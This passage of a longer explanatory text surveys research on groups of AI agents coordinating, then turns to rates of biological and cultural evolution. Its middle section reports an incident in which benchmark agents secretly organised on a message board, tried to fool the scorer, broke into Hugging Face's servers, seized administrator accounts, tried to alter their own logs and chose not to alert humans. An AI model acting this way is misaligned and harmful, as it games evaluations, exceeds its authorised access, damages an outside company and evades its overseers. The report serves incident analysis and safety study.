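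Kim and colleagues used their results to build a statistical model that predicts how a group will perform. It explained about 37% of the variation among combinations not used to build it, which is modest. It was better at choosing between structures, identifying the best of the five in 87% of cases. The most robust pattern was that groups helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually made the result worse. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study, describes this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal law. As models improve, they will pass the threshold on more of today's tasks, though people will probably also give them harder ones.

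The study provides less evidence about very large groups. Its teams had at most nine members, and the average trial used only 4,800 tokens, which leaves each agent few tokens for reasoning if several share them. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the size of a team more than triples the number of turns, and they conclude that each agent's reasoning becomes too limited beyond three or four agents. That limit applies when the token budget is fixed, but a company in a hurry could pay for a full budget for every agent. The experiment also compared success rates, and a group that solves no more tasks than one agent may still solve them sooner.

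### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested larger groups with much more computation. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

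With Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, which the independent agents were told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

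The group's real advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this approach to beat uncoordinated searching in future. Even so, the group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a company that wanted to find as many flaws as possible would benefit from using both methods. The choice of model also made a large difference, as a group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

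This task suits a large group, because an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't damage the others' work. Anthropic says agents already cooperate well when one can treat another like a tool, sending a clear request and getting a clear answer, but have more trouble treating one another as long-term colleagues with no obvious boss.

### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic tested this harder kind of cooperation by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups had instructions to form teams, some had assigned roles, and some had a chief executive who handed out the work. These differences in organization had little effect. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces, and none ran at a speed suitable for people.

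The models differed in how they handled shared code. Programmers usually change a project by submitting a *pull request*, a proposed change that somebody has to merge into the main version. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests.

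Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Anthropic counts this as better coordination, and it is if the job requires agents to work on the same thing. But human programmers also divide large projects into parts with separate owners so that they don't have to consult everybody, which is a problem only when the parts don't fit together. None of the groups produced a good game, so the experiment can't show which way of working is better, but it does show that newer models waste much less of their work on conflicts.

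### Training agents to work as an organisation

Most agents learn to complete tasks alone, so some of their trouble in groups may come from lack of practice. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation. A chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and every member received the same reward for the group's result. A time limit gave them a reason to work in parallel. Agents could post messages, share files and read one another's full records. Messages arrived only after the recipient had finished its current step.

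The trained organisations beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. They did no better on coding benchmarks, which fits Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), where two models did worse together than one did alone. Training seems to have mattered a great deal. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of organisation without this training, each did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

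Much of the improvement came from extra computation. A single agent that could use as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long. Under Amdahl's formula, nine agents would work three times as fast as one if 75% of the job could be divided among them and coordination took no time. The times are estimates calculated from the runs, not clock measurements. In one set of long tasks, the smaller organisations were slower than a single agent at first because they were hiring and planning, but they overtook it after about 24 minutes.

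The organisations also became more hierarchical as training went on. In software projects, the share of hires who led others rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of opening plans that split the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate stages for building, testing and review rose from 22% to 49%. Zarov and colleagues interpret the hierarchies as a way to limit communication overhead. If so, agents under time pressure arrived at the same solution as human firms, although their earlier training presumably included a lot of text about such firms.

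Nine agents are still far fewer than a thousand. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that developers can run that many agents on a single problem, but not how much sooner they finished than 1,000 would have. Mathematics may also suit large groups unusually well, because agents can try many different approaches and discard the ones that fail.

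### How many agents can agree without a leader

A group without a leader may have to settle questions that have no right answer, such as which file format to use. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied how large such a group can get before it fails to agree. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and chose again. The group succeeded if it became unanimous.

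The agents usually followed the majority, and one formula described nearly all the models:

P = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

P is the chance that an agent chooses option A, and m is A's lead, the share of agents for A minus the share for B. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the others. If 60% of the group favours A, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then chooses A about 60% of the time, so on average the lead doesn't grow. With a β of 3.75, it chooses A 82% of the time, and the lead grows quickly.

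A larger group needs a stronger majority force, because a few dissenting agents are enough to prevent unanimity. The required force, β, is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Most models' majority force weakened as the group grew, so at some size it fell below the requirement. Beyond that size, the time needed to agree rises exponentially, and in practice the group never agrees. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. These models are all at least two years old, and more capable models generally managed larger groups, so current ones may do better.

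De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only had to read a list of votes, not maintain relationships. The limits also apply only to leaderless groups, so a collective could avoid them by letting one agent decide for the rest.

Large groups may also agree on something bad. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the published version of the study, mentions follow-up work in which groups of agents unanimously made wrong decisions. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify agents' biases, create new ones or reverse their original preferences, and that these effects don't change in a simple way as the group grows.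 A company that tested ten agents together might therefore learn little about what a thousand of them would choose.

### Would machines stop misunderstanding one another?

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects miscommunication to almost disappear. This depends on models exchanging their internal states directly instead of writing to one another. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each of its layers passes such lists to the next. To send a message, the model has to reduce these numbers to words, which the recipient then has to turn into numbers of its own. Patel's models would skip the words and pass numbers to each other, much as the layers inside a single model already do.

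Kim and colleagues say that writing everything out as text sets a minimum on the time and expense of coordination, and that sharing internal states could change the pattern they found, but they don't test this. Like averaging weights, sharing internal states should be easiest between copies of one model.

But many of the failures in these experiments had little to do with how much information language can carry. In the hidden profile tests, the decisive fact would have fitted in a sentence, but groups still often failed to use it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a similar problem in groups told to maximise their joint revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved these models' results, and explicit communication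 rules roughly doubled the results of models that had failed through lack of skill. These are older models, but a faster channel wouldn't have helped the ones that withheld information.

Richer messages could also make large groups harder to manage. If a thousand agents broadcast their full internal states, each would have 999 to take in. Groups may do better by sharing less. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid virtual money for the chance to act and earn or lose money according to what they contribute. In several tasks, groups of limited agents coordinating this way beat a more powerful system working alone. This method is close to what Hanson recommended for copied minds, since a single number, the bid, can be enough to decide who should act next.

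Another disadvantage of exchanging internal states is that they are lists of numbers, which the people in charge would find much harder to read than messages in ordinary language. Reading thousands of messages takes time, but a company that switched to internal states to save time would lose one of its simplest ways to see what its agents were planning.

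## What did 1,200 AI agents manage to organise in July 2026?

The agents in those experiments worked together because researchers told them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and organised themselves. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

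### A message board for impossible tasks

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and prove it by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

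Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of computation left would keep looking for another way to pass. Some agents noticed traces of others in a software service they all shared, and on the evening of July 8 one of them used it to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

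| Approximate time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| July 9, morning | It hands its notes to a successor, which starts assigning work |
| July 10, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| July 11, 04:40 | An agent reads files on a Hugging Face server |
| July 11, 16:00 | An agent runs commands on Hugging Face's servers, and most of the board's traffic now concerns the attack |
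| July 12, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

The agents' main aim was to find a general way to make the benchmark's automatic scorer pass an impossible task. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, says that within four hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. The group spent most of its effort over the next few days trying to get round this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented it, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag alone.

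Hundreds of copies had read the same paper and made the same mistake. It was hard to correct because the test stopped each agent once it submitted its answer, so an agent that tried the flag and passed couldn't tell the others.

### Who assigned the work

The agent that set up the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for its notes, and PHASEONE10841 sent them. The newcomer soon became the group's main coordinator. It sent roughly a fifth of all assignments on July 9, though its share fell to about 5% by July 11 as others began coordinating too. Agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer.

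Nobody had appointed this coordinator. It seems to have led because it had the notes and the budget to keep going, and was willing to hand out jobs. It reasoned early that the board should delegate and that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. During the attack, other coordinators divided the work into "lanes", and newcomers often joined one without deliberating much.

### How mailboxes caught on

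By July 9 the board had become hard to use. Its main list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and agents had to search it for replies. At 21:13 that evening, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave messages and announced it on the board, but no other agent ever used the mailbox.

About five hours later, a different agent ran into the same problem and came up with the same solution, apparently without having seen the earlier attempt. It set up a mailbox and posted instructions for using it. A few minutes later, it tried to reply to another agent by mailbox, but that agent didn't have one, so it went back to the main list. Around five hours after that, the other agent left a message in the new mailbox and later created its own.

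The idea then spread beyond the agents working on that task. About eight hours after the reinvention, another mailbox appeared. Within seven minutes, an agent had looked inside it and set up its own in the same way, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

The mailbox that failed and the one that succeeded were nearly identical, so the quality of the idea doesn't explain why only one succeeded. The successful agent's colleagues had the same task and therefore a reason to keep writing to it, which may have been enough. It may also have helped that the agents were copies, because if nobody adopts one agent's solution, another with the same weights and the same problem may well think of it again.

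### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents also needed rules about who could change the files and tools they shared. They named owners, posted a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, and used a "veto" or "stop" to block a plan.

These rules sometimes worked well. One team let only one agent, the owner, write to a shared store. When an important file disappeared from the store and the owner didn't respond, a teammate with a backup checked how the team had handled a similar absence. It announced a countdown during which others could veto the restoration, and restored the file when no one did. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to private data, and first asked the board for consent. A colleague vetoed the email because it would manipulate a person, and the agent dropped the plan.

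Any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 on July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. Roughly half an hour later, an agent introduced signatures that let others check who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

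### What survived when the runs ended

The agents preserved the group's knowledge by writing it down. PHASEONE10841's notes let its successor continue the research without repeating it, and other agents passed on their findings as their runs were ending. Some also kept backups on the board because their environments occasionally restarted and returned their memory to an earlier state. After one restart, an agent found messages it had sent but didn't remember.

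Many agents stopped on July 12, probably because something outside the group had ended their runs. By early that morning, the attack had lost all eleven of the agents that the investigation identified as its most important coordinators. The board and its files were still there, but written notes didn't replace the coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Some agents might have lost interest anyway, because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

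Agents that arrived later also used the records. After July 13, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its signatures. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier group had left and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI erased an earlier board on July 6, but a new one was in use two days later. Erasing the messages couldn't change the model's weights. OpenAI says it had trained the internal model while earlier boards were available, and that training had reinforced this kind of communication.

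### Generous agents that got in each other's way

The agents had separate tasks and scores, so they had some reason to compete. But most shared what they found even when it brought them no clear benefit. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing, and they found only a few cases of explicit trade.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs. One agent volunteered for a test and never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning everybody not to repeat the test. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds", and it seems to have agreed.

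This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected from superorganisms of copied minds, but the agents may have been giving up less. Several volunteers thought they had disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they weren't supposed to have. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its prospects might be close to zero anyway.

The agents sometimes failed to coordinate despite their goodwill. One observed that many others were ignoring a hold. Another proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody objected. A third found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, so a job it had prepared would run the wrong thing. It suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. A veto is useful only if the agents who might object see the proposal in time, and these agents were busy with their own long jobs.

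Between July 7 and July 13, the agents posted 3,810 coordination messages, such as claims, holds and cancellations. That is about one for every ten messages that shared information or ideas. The figure leaves out the time they spent reading the board and repairing conflicts, so it can't be compared with the coordination overhead measured in controlled tests.

### From separate tasks to a shared project

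In the board's early hours, most messages were about solving the assigned tasks. The agents then changed direction without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. By July 10, most messages were about fooling the scorer, and by the afternoon of July 11, about 60% concerned Hugging Face.

About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack on Hugging Face until one confirmed that it could read files on the company's server. The share then quickly rose above 90%. The investigators analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 wanted task solutions or records of other runs, and only 25 were following a direct assignment or division of labour. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something useful.

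Hugging Face interpreted the motive a little differently. In a passage that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it believes the whole intrusion was meant to cheat the evaluation, after the agent inferred that Hugging Face might host the evaluation's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer was the stronger motive. They could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer it from the agents' actions.

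Agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their instructions. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to join. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

Whether this was goal drift depends on which goal is meant. In three days the group had drifted far from its instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw, but hardly at all from the goal of getting a passing score. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, so part of the problem existed before the first message. The board made it worse because each agent saw there that others were doing the same, and received requests that it might treat as instructions.

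### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents took many target programs that were impossible to solve as intended and built modified versions that could be. They also collected information about the scorer after the agent being scored had stopped. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison, so it's uncertain how much of this a single agent could have done.

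By July 13, the group still hadn't found a general way past the scorer. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction, or what the agents would have managed if so many hadn't stopped on July 12. If the investigators are right about the scorer, the agents broke into a real company while trying to get something they could have had on the first night.

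### How quickly people responded

| Date | Human response |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an earlier board, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
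| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model |

Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after one of them first read files on its server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Even so, most of the attack's coordinators had stopped running before the lockout.

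OpenAI took more than eleven days from the first message on the main board to understand what its agents had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials discovered in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

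An internal team had seen the agents using a board in May, and responders saw it again in June, so the delay wasn't mainly a failure to notice the agents. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or grasp the significance of the messages. Staff treated the outage as a compromised server, which they knew how to repair, and restarted the tests. OpenAI acted within hours of recognising the larger problem. On July 20 it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

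The conditions also favoured the agents, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It reports that its standard ChatGPT setup can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, including details of the main model's training and the size of some agents' budgets. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They couldn't run the main model themselves.

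The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group seem more impressive and coordinated than it was. The records seem fairly complete, since a search matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

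A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, covering the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI found that agents gained further control of its research systems on July 19, after the period that the investigators studied and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Wijk and colleagues had no records of those runs and can't rule out that agents then succeeded in altering the logs of their own actions. The agents' attempts to do so up to July 13 had apparently failed.

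## How fast do biological evolution and human culture change?

In the July incident, mailboxes went from one agent's idea to wide use in less than four days. Whether that is fast depends on the comparison. Biological evolution, which took millions of years to produce the human brain, is a poor benchmark because its speed varies and because human culture and institutions have long changed faster than human genes.

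### Predicting one generation of change

Breeders and biologists predict how far selection will move a trait with the *breeder's equation*:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average trait value of the individuals that become parents and that of the whole population. The response, R, is the difference between their offspring's average and the original population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. Some genetic effects depend on particular combinations of genes, and *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of oaks, notes that offspring don't necessarily inherit these.

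Suppose height has a heritability of 0.5, and taller people have slightly more children, so that the average parent is 0.2 standard deviations taller than the average person. (The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average height.)

1. The response is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 standard deviations per generation.
2. At that rate, the average height rises by one standard deviation in ten generations.
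3. With 25 years to a generation, that takes about 250 years.

Half of the parents' extra height disappears in their children because it came from causes such as a good diet, which genes don't transmit. The forecast also assumes that tall people keep their advantage for 250 years and that heritability stays the same. Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that the equation relies strongly on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, and nobody can directly observe whether they do.

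Selection in the wild is often weaker than in this example. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports on 45 years of red deer data, in which females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives. The selection differential was 1.37 days, but the heritability was only 0.17, so the equation predicted that births would come about a quarter of a day earlier each generation, or a day and a half earlier over the whole study.

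### Why measured rates depend on the interval

Biologists need a common unit to compare how fast deer, oaks and people evolve. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich defined the *haldane*, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, as a change of one standard deviation per generation. He calculated it from the logarithms of the measurements, so that a 10% change counts equally in a mouse and an elephant. The height example comes to 0.1 haldanes and the red deer to 0.019. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* reports rates between 0.011 and 0.126 haldanes in an invasive plant that had evolved over 11 years.

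Gingerich also found that measured rates fall as the interval between measurements grows. *Fluctuating selection* gives the relationship as:

rate = a × tᶻ, with z close to −1

Here t is the elapsed time and a is a constant. When z is exactly −1, the rate is a/t. Multiplying the rate by t gives the total change, which equals a however much time has passed. The pattern holds for intervals of up to ten million generations.

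Suppose a drought favours finches with large beaks, and the average beak size grows by 0.1 standard deviations in one generation. Wet years then favour small beaks, and the average rises and falls for centuries. If it is 0.1 standard deviations above its starting point after 1,000 generations, a biologist who compares only the first and last generations will calculate a rate of 0.0001 haldanes (standard deviations per generation). A biologist who measured only the change during the drought would calculate 0.1 haldanes, a rate a thousand times as high.

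Reversals like these are one explanation. Another is that bodies soon reach a form that works and then stay close to it, however much more time passes. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* warns that part of the pattern may also be an artefact, because a rate plotted against time is a ratio plotted against its own denominator. All three are reasons for caution when comparing rates, since a technology measured over ten years will look faster than a fossil lineage measured over a million, even if the two change in exactly the same way.

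### Milk, penicillin and flasks of bacteria

One of the best-documented recent changes in human genes lets adults digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Most mammals lose this ability after weaning. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) reports that the variant that preserves it in many Europeans was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. By the Middle Ages, 72% of people in a German sample could digest milk as adults, about the same as today. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* places most of the rise between 3000 BC and AD 1200, a span of roughly 4,000 years, or 160 generations.

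This was rapid by the standards of human genetics, though the strength of the advantage is uncertain. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* estimates it at about 2.5% per generation, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 19%. An earlier estimate was 9% to 19%.

Bacteria can evolve much faster in calendar time because they exist in huge numbers and can divide in less than an hour. Penicillin came into wide use during the Second World War. In one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcal infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. Some strains already made an enzyme that destroys the drug, and each course of treatment killed their competitors.

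The biologist Richard Lenski began the longest controlled record of evolution in 1988, when he started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how his laboratory moved 1% of each population to fresh food every day. The transferred bacteria had to multiply a hundredfold to restore the population, which takes between six and seven doublings. The laboratory also froze samples every 500 generations so that it could thaw ancestors and have them compete with their descendants.

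After 20,000 generations, the descendants' fitness in these contests had risen by about 70%, according to *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli following long-term evolution*. This took the bacteria a little over eight years, while 20,000 human generations would take half a million years. But *The stagnation paradox* points out that the 70% figure measures success against the ancestor in a shared flask. When the evolved bacteria grew alone, they yielded fewer cells than the ancestor did.

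*Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that the *E. coli* populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although biologists might once have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. One population had acquired the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. This took more than 30,000 generations, even in an environment that hardly changed.

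### Why culture can move faster

Genes pass from parents to children, so a useful variant needs at least a generation to spread. People can learn from an aunt, a rival or a stranger, several times in a life. They can also aim at an improvement, whereas mutations are random with respect to what the animal needs. A potter whose jars keep cracking, for example, can try thicker walls on the next batch and show the neighbours if it works.

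Farmers in what is now Poland were making cheese more than 7,000 years ago, when very few adults in the region could have digested fresh milk. Cheese contains much less lactose, so the farmers could eat it thousands of years before genes for digesting fresh milk became common among their descendants.

Culture can also go for centuries with little change. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept using the same kind of small stone blades for more than 3,000 years (Perreault 2012, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*). People who depart from their group's customs risk punishment, and many prefer to do what others do. Meanwhile, the beaks of Darwin's finches change measurably from one year to the next. So it isn't obvious that culture must change faster than biology, and Perreault set out to measure whether it does.

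### Perreault's comparison

Perreault, an archaeologist, collected 573 rates of change in technologies and compared them with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies from earlier research. The technologies came mostly from North American sites, and each rate described one measurement, such as the width of a stone point, the thickness of a pot or the length of a longhouse. He used an older unit than the haldane, the *darwin*, because haldanes require standard deviations, which archaeologists often don't report, and a generation length, which is unclear for objects such as pots. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years.

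On a simple average, the technologies changed about one and a half times as fast as the animals. But cultural rates also fell as the interval grew, and this average included rates measured over different lengths of time. To compare the groups over equal intervals, Perreault fitted a line for each group relating its rates to interval length, and accounted for some studies contributing many more rates than others.

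| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Technologies (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Over a thousand years, a typical animal measurement changed by 6% and a typical technological one by 42%. Culture's advantage therefore came more from changes that kept adding up than from quick changes, while animals' bodies tended to stay close to their original measurements. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, leaving out fossils and counting a human generation as 20 years, technologies changed faster than animals at every interval.

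The true gap may be larger than these figures suggest. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters adopted a new style or other people moved in. Perreault used only places where the population seemed continuous, which probably excluded some of the fastest cultural changes. Some of the quick changes in animals may not be evolution either, since well-fed animals grow larger without genetic change.

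Armand Leroi of Imperial College London and his colleagues measured 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, along with 2,210 car models and other cultural products. Scientific American reports that these evolved at generally the same pace as many animal populations. This contradicts Perreault's data less than it seems to, because fifty years is a short interval and the gap in those data was small over short intervals. Many of the animals also have much shorter generations than people do, so a culture that evolves as fast as they do is changing far faster than human genes.

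### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich uses the idea of the collective brain, which Patel used in his essay on automated firms, to explain why some cultures accumulate skills faster than others. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come mainly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and much less from isolated geniuses. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. On this view, a society invents more when more people are in contact, when they copy one another accurately and when they differ enough to try different things.

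Henrich had earlier put the effect of numbers into a simple model. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person available. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill changes each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who share what they know, α is the typical loss in copying, and β measures how widely learners' results vary. If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 50 loses about 0.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of 200 gains about 0.9. The break-even size is about 83. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 helps only as much as going from 100 to 200, because the formula uses the logarithm of N.

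Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that islands in Oceania with more people and more contact had more tools, that larger cities produce more patents per person, and that laboratory volunteers get better at difficult tasks when they can copy several people. They also cite an analysis of 166 countries in which technologies spread faster and faster over the past 200 years.

Critics found this unconvincing as an account of prehistory. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) identified eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risks of the local environment, and only two of the eight supported Henrich. The critics also disputed his main example, Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich had argued that the isolated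 islanders gradually lost complex skills. The critics replied that the only artefact the islanders are known to have given up is the bone point, which people made by breaking a bone and rubbing it on something rough. The Tasmanians went on producing baskets and seaworthy canoes, which are harder to make.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the theory concerns how many people share information, which a census can't measure for groups that trade and intermarry with their neighbours. They also pointed out that the model doesn't require everyone to copy the best person. If learners mostly copy their parents and only sometimes copy someone better, skills change more slowly but the break-even size stays the same.

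The point about the census is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to work out who was in contact with whom thousands of years ago. Comparisons between societies still give mixed results, even among the critics. Mark Collard, a co-author of the critique, had earlier found support for the theory. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reported that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools.

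Experiments let researchers control who learns from whom, but their results also conflict. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. The planes improved over the generations only when volunteers saw one person's planes, perhaps because those who saw more had too much to keep in mind. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups made the most complex virtual objects when they were large but only partly connected. This fits the simulation in which fully connected agents all copied the same fairly good solution.

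Contact and accurate copying therefore seem to help with difficult skills, while the effect of group size is much less certain. A group of AI agents could be huge and copy almost perfectly, but it may lack variety, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

### Institutions on the same scale

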